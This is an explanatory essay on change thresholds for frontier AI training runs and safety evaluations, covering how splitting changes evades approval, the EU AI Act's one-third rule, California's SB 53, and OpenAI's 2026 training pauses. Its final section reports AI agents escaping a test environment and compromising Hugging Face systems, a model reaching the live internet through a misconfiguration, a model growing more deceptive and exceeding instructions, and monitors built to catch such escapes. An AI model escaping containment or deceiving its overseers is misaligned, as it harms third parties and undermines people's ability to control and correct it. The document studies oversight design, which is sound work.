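# Change thresholds for AI training runs and safety evaluations, and whether splitting defeats them

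## How a change threshold works and how splitting can defeat it

A change threshold is the size or kind of change above which the holder of an approval must obtain a new one. The holder may make changes below the threshold freely. Such thresholds are used where an authority approves a plan, product or protocol in advance and the holder then keeps working on it. The version the authority last approved is the authorised baseline. Some form of this arrangement applies to nuclear plants, medical devices, clinical trials and public contracts.

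Frontier AI, meaning general-purpose models that match or exceed the most capable ones in existence, could be treated the same way. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), a study of how companies that rent out computing power could help regulate AI, describes a provider refusing to serve a developer until the developer has notified the government of a large training run or obtained approval for it. A developer with such an approval would want to know what it could change afterwards without asking again, and the regulator would want to know whether the developer could avoid seeking approval for a large change by splitting it into small ones.

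Reviewing every change would remove the difficulty but is impractical because there are far too many. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, noted that at the end of 2024 the public model library Hugging Face listed more than 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama models, and concluded that regulators could not practically track modification on that scale. Reviewing no changes also fails, because after enough of them the approval no longer describes the system in use. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) lists the ways AI systems keep changing (model updates, retraining, fresh data, new tools, new surrounding software) and warns that each one can alter the risks and invalidate the earlier safety evidence.

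### What a developer might change

Developers build a large language model in stages. In pre-training, the model learns from a very large and varied dataset and acquires its general knowledge and abilities. In fine-tuning, developers train an existing model further on a smaller, specially prepared dataset, usually to adapt it to a task or make it follow instructions. In reinforcement learning, the model produces outputs, a scoring system grades them, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. When the grades are based on people's preferences, this is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. A training run is one planned period of any of these kinds of training.

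The size of a training run is usually measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations. Each operation is one piece of arithmetic on numbers in the format that computers use for decimals. In *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues compare the number of operations in a run with the distance a car has travelled, and the operations a chip performs per second with the car's speed. Pistillo and Villalobos use an estimate that a run of 10²⁶ FLOP costs around 100 million dollars. They also cite a 2023 estimate that fine-tuning typically costs under 1% as much as pre-training.

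An approval could also cover the safety tests that developers run on their models. An evaluation protocol sets out in writing a test's tasks, model settings, permitted tools, number of attempts, scoring and pass mark. Changing the protocol changes what a pass means, even if the model stays the same.

### Five choices in any scheme

Whoever writes a change threshold has to decide what to measure, which baseline to use, whether to assess changes individually or add them up, what period to cover, and who judges whether a change crosses the threshold.

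Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) compare three possible measures in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*. Training compute, the number of operations spent on training, is easy to measure and to forecast early, but they call it a very imperfect proxy for risk. Capabilities, meaning what the model can do in tests, track risk better but take more work to establish. Estimates of risk itself would be ideal in theory but are still highly unreliable. According to Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, there is also no agreed standard for measuring compute. They report that most estimates cover only the final pre-training run and leave out test runs and fine-tuning, whereas the European Union's AI Act also counts fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data. A scheme that sets a limit of 10% therefore has to specify what the 10% is a percentage of.

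The choice of baseline matters. A scheme can measure each change from the version that the authority approved or from the version that exists on the day of the change. The second is a moving baseline, which includes every earlier unapproved change, so the next change is measured from an already altered plan.

A threshold can be applied through a per-change rule, which compares each change with the threshold on its own, or a cumulative rule, which adds up all changes since the last approval and compares the total. Courts often treat legal claims the way a per-change rule treats changes. Porat and Posner, in *Aggregation and law*, give the case of a plaintiff with two independent claims, each with a 0.4 probability of being valid. The probability that at least one is valid is 1 − 0.6², or 0.64, yet the plaintiff will usually lose, because courts judge each claim separately. They add that two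 claims of misconduct, each too slight to justify a remedy, also usually fail even where together they would be serious enough.

A scheme that adds up changes must also set how far back to count. US currency rules, in the Code of Federal Regulations (2014), add up a customer's cash transactions over one business day. Australian merger control, according to the professional network GGI, combines acquisitions in the same or related markets over a rolling three years. Neither period clearly suits AI. Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues report that the compute behind notable models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2010 and May 2024. At that rate, compute doubles about every six months, or about six times in three years. Counting from the last approval avoids having to choose a fixed period, but once small changes have used up the allowance, even a trivial further change needs approval.

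It also matters who classifies a change, because the holder knows the most about it and has the most to gain from calling it small. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's commitment to reassess later versions of a model if they show "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance", which the developer determines with its own tests. For compute, an outside check looks feasible. *Governing Through the Cloud* notes that cloud providers already record which hardware a customer used and for how long, and judges those billing records highly difficult or impossible for the customer to alter. The same study finds that providers currently cannot see what a customer's code or data contains without inspecting it directly, so they could confirm that a run grew by 9% but not that its training data had switched from poetry to virology.

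### Eight increases of nine per cent

Suppose a regulator approves a training run at 5×10²⁶ FLOP and lets the developer make any change under 10% without asking. The limit applies to each change separately, and the baseline moves to the new figure after each one. The developer then raises the planned compute by 9% eight times in a row.

| Increase | Planned compute (10²⁶ FLOP) | Rise over the original approval | Under a cumulative rule |
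| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 5.45 | 9% | free |
| 2 | 5.94 | 19% | needs approval |
| 3 | 6.48 | 30% | free |
| 4 | 7.06 | 41% | needs approval |
| 5 | 7.69 | 54% | free |
| 6 | 8.39 | 68% | needs approval |
| 7 | 9.14 | 83% | free |
| 8 | 9.96 | 99% | needs approval |

Eight increases of 9% nearly double the run (1.09⁸ = 1.99), and the developer never needs to ask. The first increase alone adds 4.5×10²⁵ FLOP, which costs about $45 million at the price above.

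A cumulative rule stops this at the second increase, because the total since the last approval is then 18.8%. The last column of the table assumes that the regulator grants each request and that each approved version becomes the new baseline. The developer can still double the run this way, but it has to explain itself four times, and the regulator can refuse.

Two apparent fixes help much less. One is to keep the per-change rule but always calculate the 10% from the approved figure, so that each step under the threshold is smaller than 5×10²⁵ FLOP however large the run becomes. The run then grows linearly instead of compounding. Eight steps of 4.5×10²⁵ FLOP still bring it to 8.6×10²⁶ FLOP, a rise of 72%, and the rule allows a ninth. The other is to lower the threshold. With a limit of 1%, doubling the run takes about 70 steps instead of eight, which is tedious but not difficult if each step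 is only an edit to a planning document.

Small cuts to an evaluation protocol also compound. If a test gives a model 1,000 attempts at a dangerous task, eight successive 9% cuts leave about 470. If the model succeeds once in a thousand tries on average, the chance of seeing at least one success falls from 63% to 38%.

Splitting can also defeat a threshold that measures capability instead of compute. A doubled run should produce a visibly stronger model, but if the doubling is split into small changes and each is measured separately, each can be too small to detect. Pistillo and Villalobos looked for the smallest increase in training compute that makes a detectable difference to a model. They used the scaling law from DeepMind's *Chinchilla* paper, an empirical formula that relates compute to test loss (how badly a model predicts text it has not seen), and put the random variation in loss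 at about 1%. An improvement therefore has to reach about 2% for one to be 95% certain it is real. In their simplified form of the law, loss falls with compute to the power 0.15, so the required increase is 0.98^(−1/0.15) = 1.144, or 14.4%.

Under the same formula, a single 9% increase in the example lowers the loss by about 1.3%, which is within the noise. All eight together lower it by about 10%, which would be obvious. The formula is rough, and test loss is not the same as dangerous ability. Still, a developer that tested after each step and compared the result only with the previous step could report in good faith, eight times, that it had found no significant change. To detect the total change, the developer has to compare each new version with the approved one.

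For this reason, Pistillo and Villalobos proposed a rule that adds fine-tuning runs together. They recommended that the United States count fine-tuning towards its compute threshold once it exceeds 15% of the original training compute, "in one instance or in the aggregate". The executive order they wanted to amend has since been revoked, but another scheme could adopt the rule without much trouble.

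### Splitting, accumulation and misclassification

The eight increases could come about in more than one way, and the remedy depends on which.

A developer who wants to double a training run, and knows that doubling needs approval, can deliberately split the increase into steps below the threshold. Fennell (2020) observes in *Sizing Up Categories* that the discontinuities legal categories create are intentional shortcuts for simplifying information, and that strategic behaviour can distort the signals the categories give. In a scheme with a 10% limit, for example, a long record of 9% changes mostly reflects the limit itself.

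The best-known form of splitting is in finance. US banks must report large cash transactions, and some customers break up their deposits to stay under the reporting limit, which lawyers call structuring. *Governing Through the Cloud* compares this to AI developers disguising their computing work. US law has two rules against it. Under the first, if a bank knows that several cash transactions are by or on behalf of the same person and they total more than $10,000 in one business day, it must treat them as one, regardless of the customer's intent. This rule is easy to apply, but a customer who deposits $9,000 in cash on Monday and $9,000 on Tuesday escapes it. The second rule, set out in eCFR's *Structured transactions*, forbids anyone to structure transactions "for the purpose of evading" the report, and the definition in the Code of Federal Regulations covers transactions on any number of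 days and at any number of institutions. It therefore covers the Tuesday deposit, but only if the authorities can prove that the customer split the money to avoid the report, which is harder than adding up a day's transactions.

*Governing Through the Cloud* considers an AI developer who, like a depositor using several banks, trains one model in sequence across several cloud providers or accounts so that no single provider sees a total above the reporting threshold. It proposes monitoring the rate of computing as well as the total, because a developer who needs to finish a frontier-sized run within a reasonable time must rent a frontier-sized amount of hardware from each provider or account in turn.

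The same sequence of changes can accumulate without anyone trying to avoid the threshold. *Environmental Degradation and the Tyranny of Small Decisions* (Odum, 1982) applies a phrase from the economist Alfred Kahn to harms that resulted from many separate small decisions, such as the loss of prime farmland and the mismanagement of the Florida Everglades. At an AI developer, one team might refresh the data, another lengthen the run and a third connect a new tool, each with a good reason and none aware of the running total. A ban on evasion doesn't prevent this, because nobody is evading the threshold. A cumulative rule helps, along with a person assigned to track the total.

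From outside, deliberate splitting can look identical to the ordinary accumulation of changes. This is a strong argument for relying mainly on the cumulative rule and keeping the ban on evasion in reserve, because the regulator then does not have to establish intent before requiring an application. It does need an aggregation test, a rule for deciding when several changes count as one. Environmental regulators in particular have had to work out such tests at length. Increases in compute are easy to add together, but a new dataset, a new tool and a longer run have no common unit.

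Misclassification involves a single change that the holder puts on the wrong side of the threshold. Suppose a developer adds 8% to its final pre-training run, and spends another 4% of the original compute on generating synthetic data and 3% on extra fine-tuning. If the scheme counts only pre-training, the change is 8% and needs no approval, but if it counts everything, as the AI Act does for its own threshold, the change is 15% and needs approval. A developer that reports 8% may be cheating, or may have read an unclear rule in the way that suited it. A cumulative rule does not solve this, because it adds up the figures the holder supplies, even if they are wrong. Misclassification calls for clear definitions, records that someone else can check, and a reviewer who did not make the change.

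### Cheap changes with large effects

A threshold of cost or compute can also fail when the developer makes a single change, measures it correctly and hides nothing, because the measure can be a poor guide to the risk. Pistillo and Villalobos hold that fine-tuning rarely alters a model's general capabilities, but they acknowledge an exception in which fine-tuning at 0.1% to 1% of the pre-training cost drastically improved performance. In the example above, the allowance of just under 10% would fit nine such rounds at 1% each, or nearly a hundred at 0.1%. Adding the rounds up correctly would not help, since a single round might drastically improve performance.

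A developer can improve a finished model's answers without more training by using more compute on each one, for instance by generating many attempts and choosing the best. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times the usual optimum of inference compute can usually substitute for about a hundredfold increase in training compute. A threshold defined in training FLOP would miss this change entirely. It can also overstate a change. If a hardware fault forces a developer to repeat a fifth of a run, the repeated training adds to the FLOP count, but the developer may end up with the same model it had planned.

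Koessler and colleagues would therefore use compute only as a first filter and make capability the main trigger for extra safety measures. For changes, that suggests adding a second threshold to the one for compute, so that some kinds of change need approval at any size. Someone would have to list these kinds in advance, and nobody will foresee every dangerous change that uses little compute. In some countries, competition authorities can handle unforeseen cases by calling in a merger for review even if it falls below the size limit. The law firm A&O Shearman reports in *Driving uncertainty* that the Italian authority has called in ten transactions since 2023, of which two ended in remedies and one was abandoned. The authority chose these ten cases, so they are weak evidence of how often small mergers cause problems, but they include some problem mergers that a size limit alone would have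 let through. If an AI regulator had a similar power, the holder of an approval could no longer be sure that any change is exempt from review.

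## How EU and California law count modifications to AI models

The European Union already has a numerical threshold for changes to an AI model, set at one third of the compute that went into the original. A company that crosses it doesn't need permission, but becomes legally responsible for the modified model and takes on a set of duties. The officials who wrote the threshold faced most of the choices that the author of an approval scheme would face. They didn't settle which baseline applies when someone modifies a model a second time, or whether to add modifications together.

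The threshold is an interpretation of the AI Act, the EU's 2024 regulation on artificial intelligence. The Act places duties on the provider of a general-purpose AI model, roughly whoever develops the model and puts it on the EU market under their own name. Under the Act, a company can fine-tune someone else's model into a new one, but the Act does not specify when that company becomes a provider itself. The European Commission, which enforces this part of the Act, addressed that question in July 2025 in its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models*. The guidelines are not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

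Under the guidelines, the Commission normally treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is among the most advanced and poses "systemic risk", which brings heavier duties.

### The one-third rule

Under the guidelines, a company that modifies another company's model becomes a provider only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Because that is hard to judge, the Commission adds an "indicative criterion", which is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute.

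The European Commission's FAQ omits the word "indicative" and presents the one-third threshold as the rule. A company planning to stay just under the threshold should rely on the guidelines instead. Under the guidelines, the test is whether the change is significant. Exceeding one third is a sign that it is, but each case still needs its own assessment. A modifier that uses 30% therefore has a good argument that it is not a provider, but no guarantee.

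The Commission chose a proportion over a fixed amount because the same modification takes more compute on a larger model. Fine-tuning on a given set of documents takes about ten times the compute if the model has ten times the parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). The same work would therefore exceed a fixed limit on a large model but not on a small one.

The Commission's one-third threshold is high. The formula that Pistillo and Villalobos used for their 15% proposal implies that a third more training compute lowers a model's test loss by about 4%, twice the improvement they needed to be confident that a change was real. The Commission accepts that few modifications may currently meet its criterion and describes it as primarily forward-looking.

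*On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025), which compares ways to decide which modifiers to regulate, says a threshold based on a share of compute is fairly easy to measure and falls mainly on companies that have money. The paper also notes that a developer could stop fine-tuning just below the threshold or restructure its training to need less compute, and that this threshold, like any compute measure, misses changes that take little compute but raise the risk.

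A modifier often doesn't know how much compute the original developer used. If it cannot reasonably be expected to know the figure and cannot estimate it, the European Commission replaces the limit with a third of one of the Act's thresholds. The limit is then a third of 10²⁵ FLOP (about 3.3×10²⁴) for a model with systemic risk, and a third of 10²³ FLOP (about 3.3×10²²) for any other general-purpose model.

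Under the guidelines, developers of models with systemic risk should count nearly all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, including compute used to generate private synthetic data. If a developer generates 100 samples and keeps the best ten, it counts the compute for all 100. Developers may leave out compute used for safety testing, failed experiments and generating publicly accessible synthetic data. In distillation, where a new model learns to imitate the behaviour of a "parent" model, they may also leave out the compute that trained the parent. Some of these exclusions look easy to use to stay under the threshold. For example, a modifier near the threshold could apparently lower its count by publishing the synthetic data it had generated. For models without systemic risk, developers count only compute that directly updates the model's parameters.

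All these figures are approximate, because the Commission accepts estimates with an error of up to 30%. If a developer reports 3×10²⁵ FLOP for its model, the true figure could be anywhere from 2.1×10²⁵ to 3.9×10²⁵, and a third of it could be from 0.7×10²⁵ to 1.3×10²⁵.

The Commission does not appear to have revised the guidelines in 2026. In May, its download page still dated them 18 July 2025 and listed no later version. *EU AI Act News* (2026), a bulletin from the law firm Mayer Brown, dates them 18 July 2026 in one place and 28 April 2026 in another, but its description matches the 2025 text, so those dates are probably mistakes.

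### What a modifier takes on

A new provider of an ordinary general-purpose model has light duties. It has to document the model, give information to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The European Commission limits these duties to the modification, so the new provider does not have to document the work that others did earlier.

If the original model has systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified version has it too. The modifier must then evaluate the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. It must also notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the criterion or learning that it will. The notification includes an estimate of the compute, to two significant figures, and explains how the modifier calculated it.

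The company notifies the Commission but does not apply for its approval. It may argue in the notification that the model does not pose systemic risk, but the duties apply while the Commission decides whether to accept the argument. After notification, the Commission can demand information, test the model, require the company to reduce risks or withdraw the model, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers took effect on 2 August 2026. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body for these models, sent its first formal requests on 24 August.

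A company has less reason to split its work under such a scheme than under one where permission could be refused, because crossing the threshold adds expense and work but does not stop the project. The incentive to split is strongest for models with systemic risk, where a modifier just under the threshold has no provider duties and one just over it has all of them.

### Three modifications of 0.9×10²⁵ FLOP

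The example starts with a model trained with 3×10²⁵ FLOP, which puts it in the systemic-risk class. The model then goes through three modifications of 0.9×10²⁵ FLOP each, just under the threshold of one third of the original training compute, or 1×10²⁵ FLOP. All figures in the table are in units of 10²⁵ FLOP.

| Modification | Compute already in the model | Limit measured from that version | Limit measured from the first model | Total added so far |
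| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 3.9 | 1.3 | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| 3 | 4.8 | 1.6 | 1.0 | 2.7 |

If each modification is counted separately, none reaches the limit from either baseline. If they are counted together and the first model remains the baseline, the second modification brings the total to 1.8, above the limit of 1.0. Together, all the modifications use 90% as much compute as the original training.

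The guidelines contain no rule for adding successive modifications together. The criterion refers to the compute used for "the modification", in the singular, and has no equivalent of "in the aggregate", the phrase Pistillo and Villalobos recommended. The guidelines also do not specify which model is the "original" when somebody modifies an already modified version. The annex on compute weakly suggests that the baseline moves with each modification, because a developer that starts from existing weights (a trained model's parameters) must count the compute that produced them. The version that enters the second modification would therefore have a baseline of 3.9×10²⁵ FLOP. With a moving baseline, three modifications that each used just under a third of the baseline compute would multiply the total compute by almost 2.4.

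If one company makes all three modifications, the Commission could reasonably treat them as one. Its underlying test is whether the model has changed significantly, and a company that keeps training the same model for the same product has arguably made one long modification with pauses. The company would probably be safe if it made the modifications a year apart for unrelated customers, but if it planned all three from the start, it would be taking a real risk by relying on the guidelines' use of the singular "modification". The guidelines set no time period and list no factors for linking modifications, so the cases in between are hard to predict.

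Now suppose that three unconnected companies make one modification each, with each building on the version before. Adding up the modifications is harder to justify in this case, because it would make the second company a provider on account of the first company's work. On the literal reading, nobody becomes a provider of the modified model, although the modifiers contributed 47% of its compute (2.7 out of 5.7). The European Commission justifies the one-third line partly by arguing that the original developer cannot reasonably foresee how a larger modification would change the systemic risk. It is hard to see how that developer could foresee the effect of three modifications by strangers that together come to 90% of the original compute.

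A modifier that neither knows the original model's compute nor can estimate it has a fallback limit of 3.3×10²⁴ FLOP. Each modification in the example is 2.7 times that, so all three companies would become providers under the fallback, although none would if they knew the original compute. Modifiers therefore have good reason to find it out, and an original developer that keeps it secret can leave them with a much lower limit. The effect should be smaller for open models with published sizes and training data, because outsiders can estimate their compute.

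*Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) traces this uncertainty to two questions the Act leaves unsettled: what counts as a model, and how much change makes a new one. The paper mentions a 2025 proposal to treat a modified model as new if its behaviour has changed, measured either directly or through proxies. In the example, this test would work best if it compared the third version with the original rather than with the second.

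### Changes by the original developer

The one-third rule does not apply to the company that made the model. The European Commission treats a model's lifecycle as starting with the large pre-training run and including everything the provider, or someone acting on its behalf, later does to the model, before or after release. Under this reading, a developer could triple the compute used to train its own model through fine-tuning without creating a new model.

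The provider of a model already above 10²⁵ FLOP has the full set of duties from the start, so it gains nothing by keeping its changes small. It must keep the documentation up to date and assess systemic risk continuously. The Commission suggests combining ongoing measures with more thorough ones at regular intervals and before key decisions. The guidelines do not specify how large a change must be to require a thorough reassessment.

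For a model below 10²⁵ FLOP, compute is counted cumulatively, so splitting training into smaller rounds does not avoid the threshold. The provider must estimate the total before the large pre-training run starts, then monitor actual and expected compute throughout the model's life. If it trains a model with 0.8×10²⁵ FLOP and fine-tunes it three times with 0.1×10²⁵ each, the third round takes the total to 1.1×10²⁵, and the provider has to notify the Commission even though no single round was large.

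The Commission's guidelines do not address the case where another company takes a model over the same line using less than a third of the original compute. For example, a company that adds 0.25×10²⁵ FLOP to a model of 0.8×10²⁵ adds only 31% of the original compute, but brings the total to 1.05×10²⁵. Moving a model into the systemic-risk class is probably a significant change in systemic risk, which would make the company a provider even though it is below the indicative criterion of one third.

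One procedure in the guidelines comes close to an authorised baseline. If the Commission accepts a provider's argument that a model above 10²⁵ FLOP does not pose systemic risk, the provider no longer has the extra duties. It must notify the Commission again if any of the facts behind the decision change substantially, and the Commission may then reverse its decision. Because the current facts are compared with those in the decision, rather than with the previous version of the model, a series of small changes should eventually count as a substantial one. The guidelines do not define "substantial".

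Most of the detail on reassessment is in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document that providers can follow to show they comply with the Act. The European Commission's introductory web page, *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, lists a Model Report among the documents that providers send to the AI Office under the Code's safety chapter. In this report, the provider argues that the model's systemic risks are acceptable.

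The Code's triggers for updating the report appear to depend on risk rather than compute. In outline, a signatory must update the report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that the case for accepting the risks no longer holds, for example because further training, new tools or more inference compute have materially changed what the model can do. If the signatory is making the change deliberately, it should finish the new risk assessment, including any repeat evaluations, before releasing the changed model. It also appears that a signatory must update the report every six months for its most capable models, with exceptions. The precise conditions are in the Code itself.

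If that outline is right, the Code can catch changes that use too little compute to reach a compute threshold, and the six-monthly update requires somebody to review accumulated small changes together. The Code's weakness is that the developer decides whether its own case still holds. A provider that does not sign the Code has to show compliance another way, and the European Commission warns that such providers may receive more requests for information, including about modifications throughout the model's life.

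### Substantial modification of high-risk systems

The AI Act has a separate change threshold for high-risk AI systems, which are products built for sensitive uses such as ranking job applicants or advising on anaesthesia. Before such a system goes on the market, its provider must show through a conformity assessment that it meets the Act's requirements. The assessed version serves as an authorised baseline, and a large enough change requires a new assessment, which is the closest thing in the Act to a renewed approval.

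CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) analyses how the threshold works. CERRE is a Brussels think tank whose members include regulators, companies and universities, and the paper's series had support or input from Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft. Article 3(23) defines a substantial modification as a change after release that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial assessment, and that either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the purpose for which the system was assessed. Article 43(4) requires a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification, but EU product guidance allows the provider to skip tests on aspects that the change does not affect.

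Article 43(4) also exempts some changes to systems that keep learning after release. A change is not a substantial modification if the provider determined it in advance, documented it in the initial assessment, and keeps it within the limits set then. US and European medical device regulators use similar pre-approved change plans. CERRE observes that the exemption gives providers a strategic choice about how broadly to define the first assessment, since a broad one leaves less to reassess later. A provider that wants freedom to make changes can therefore describe them broadly at the outset instead of splitting them. The rule's protection then depends on how closely the assessor reads the description.

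CERRE tests the definition on a retailer that buys a system for ranking applicants to entry-level jobs. If the retailer starts using it to judge existing staff for promotion, feeds it attendance records and adds analysis of video recordings, the change is very likely substantial. Smaller changes are harder to classify. The retailer might retrain the system periodically on the latest twelve months of applications, which could slightly shift its accuracy across demographic groups. It might adjust the scoring weights and lower the cut-off through a settings page, which could change the risk without changing the code or the training data. The vendor might replace the underlying general-purpose model with a newer one. CERRE finds no clear answer in the Act for these cases and asks the AI Office for worked examples of changes that are substantial and changes that are not.

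The retraining case shows how small changes could add up without meeting the definition. Suppose each of ten updates lowers the system's accuracy for older applicants by half a percentage point. Each update alone might not affect compliance, but together they lower accuracy for those applicants by five points. Although the baseline is fixed at the initial assessment, the test applies to "a change", so a provider can clear each update separately. CERRE generally wants routine updates to stay outside the rules, but it suggests that the AI Office consider a cumulative rule as a backstop, with a periodic check on whether a series of smaller updates has together become a substantial modification. CERRE adds that the benefit of this check needs weighing against the extra burden on providers.

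A change to one system can also affect another that nobody has modified. CERRE describes a hospital that uses AI systems from different vendors, each assessed separately and passed. One scores surgical patients' risk of death or serious complications. Another monitors patients on the ward after surgery, and its alarm goes off sooner for those with high scores and later for those with low ones. The vendor of the scoring system then recalibrates it on a larger and more recent group of patients, as its change plan allows, and it becomes more accurate for elderly people. On its own, the update is probably not a substantial modification. But a given score now means something different, and the alarm system may perform worse because its vendor validated it with the old scores. A vendor that counted only its own changes would miss this, since the scoring vendor has made one permitted change and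 the alarm vendor has made none.

The Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 on high-risk classification contain a partial aggregation test. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act*, a legal summary, the Commission would treat several AI systems as one if their joint outputs materially influence a decision about an individual. It would also assess split architectures as a whole to prevent circumvention. For example, a vendor could not avoid the high-risk rules by dividing a recruitment tool into four harmless-looking components. The test determines whether a configuration is high-risk at a given moment, but it does not add up successive changes or specify which vendor in the hospital would have to seek a new assessment.

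The EU has postponed these provisions, so nobody has had to apply them yet. According to Mayer Brown, they will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in sensitive uses such as employment and education, and from 2 August 2028 to safety components of regulated products. The amended Act will apply to operators of systems already in service by then only if the design changes significantly afterwards. Companies with older systems will therefore have a reason to keep each redesign small. Their incentive is stronger than that of companies whose systems are already covered, because one significant change would bring an older system under all the rules.

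### California's running total

California's SB 53, a 2025 law on transparency at frontier AI developers, also uses a compute threshold but appears to count compute differently. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. That total seems to include the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification that the developer applies to an earlier model. As in the EU, a developer that crosses the threshold takes on duties, here mainly to publish safety information, but does not need approval. Readers may want to check the statute's wording before relying on this description of the count.

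On that reading, a developer that trained a model with 8×10²⁵ operations and then modified it three times with 0.9×10²⁵ each would reach 10.7×10²⁵, crossing the 10²⁶ threshold at the third modification. Dividing the work differently would not avoid the threshold, because only the total counts. The EU's 10²⁵ threshold also applies to the total for a model's original provider. The one-third rule measures each modification as a share of what came before, without adding modifications together.

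A fixed total is limited as a change threshold because a model can cross it only once. If a developer raised an approved run from 5×10²⁶ to 10×10²⁶ FLOP, the run would be above California's threshold both before and after the change, so comparing its compute with the threshold would not reveal the change.

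## Approval of changes to training runs at frontier developers

No law in force appears to require a developer to get approval before changing a frontier training run. The closest equivalents are decisions developers make themselves, under safety policies they wrote and can rewrite. OpenAI made several such decisions publicly in the summer of 2026, when it held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run while smaller training went on. By OpenAI's account, the size of the run was only one consideration, so the company was not simply applying a size threshold.

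### OpenAI's pause in the summer of 2026

In July, OpenAI agents taking a test of hacking ability escaped their test environment and compromised systems at Hugging Face. In early August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, a model still in development, had reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability. A model at that level can, for example, find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without human help. OpenAI's policy on severe risks, the Preparedness Framework, defines the level. Under the version described in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model at the lower "High" level needs safeguards before release. A Critical model also needs them during development, so the finding affected training as well as release.

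OpenAI described what it restricted, and why, mainly in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) and *Path to Astra* (2026).

| When | What OpenAI held back | What separated it from work that continued |
| --- | --- | --- |
| After the July incident | Use of frontier models in research clusters | Whether the work could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet |
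| From 7 August | Internal work involving Astra | Whether the work met new security controls |
| Two weeks, announced 18 August | Reinforcement learning on the latest models | Whether OpenAI intended the model for deployment |
| Until 28 August | The largest planned frontier reinforcement learning run | Size, and the state of the evidence and safeguards |
| Still held on 1 September | Some smaller experimental runs | Not explained |

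OpenAI held back the largest run so that it could first use smaller ones to see how the models behaved, check its safeguards and gather more evidence of alignment, meaning that the models act as intended and respond to human oversight. This is a reasonable argument for a size threshold, because a small run can serve as a pilot for a large one. But OpenAI gave no figure in FLOP, dollars or chips for the run it held back or for those it allowed, so outsiders can't tell whether the largest permitted run was half the size of the one held back or a hundredth.

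By 1 September the order had partly reversed. OpenAI had restarted the large run after new safety and security requirements for its training environment were in place, but was still holding back some smaller experimental runs. A threshold based only on size could not produce that result. The readiness of the environment seems to have mattered at least as much as size.

The company's new monitoring rule depends on the model's capability instead. Automated detectors must monitor all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor. A developer could not avoid such a rule by splitting a run, because every part would still involve a model at or above that capability level.

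A capability rule depends on someone classifying the model correctly, which OpenAI failed to do with the model that escaped in July. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reports that the company was not monitoring the model because, according to chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, it had underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI has since extended monitoring to all frontier reinforcement learning runs and evaluations, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. When OpenAI replayed the July incident through the new system, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the escape, more than 30 hours before the agents breached Hugging Face. Exempting fewer cases requires more compute, because monitoring adds roughly 20% to the inference compute being monitored.

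OpenAI announced the hold as a company decision and did not name the person or committee responsible. Its own framework required it to slow work on Astra, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), and a White House official said that the company had told the administration voluntarily. OpenAI was more specific about stopping work already in progress. If the monitors report a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the safety, security and research teams should pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

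Several smaller runs in sequence could also have amounted to one large run during the hold, because reinforcement learning can start from an already trained model. OpenAI published no limit on the total.

### Safety cases and changes after approval

In September, a model in training exploited a network misconfiguration and reached the live internet. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models. In a separate decision, it cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had become more deceptive and more likely to exceed its instructions. On 29 September, the company published guidelines for safer training. They cover only reinforcement learning and leave out internal and external deployment, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

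The guidelines' long-term aim is a safety case for each frontier training run. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. OpenAI wants to apply the idea earlier, to training, but calls this an "aspirational north star" and accepts that it cannot yet match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

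The blogger thezvi outlined the guidelines in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. Under them, the research lead, the Head of Safety and the Chief Scientist approve a run. Staff record dissenting views, and the company keeps the ability to pause a run or roll it back to an earlier state. The approvers are all senior staff of the company that wants to do the training, and thezvi would add the board and members of technical staff.

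The outline contains no rule for changes after approval. Pausing and rolling back are responses to model misbehaviour, which a team may not see when it extends a run by 9% or adds a dataset halfway through. The guidelines recommend reviewing training data with AI agents and by hand. A dataset added later might go through the same review, but that review would not necessarily reopen approval of the whole run.

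OpenAI hopes to put the cancelled model's base model through more rounds of reinforcement learning and build later GPT-6 models from it. If it treats each round as a new run, each round needs its own safety case, and the approvers have to decide whether to compare the result with the base model or only with the previous round. If it treats the rounds as changes to one run, it needs a rule for when a change requires new signatures.

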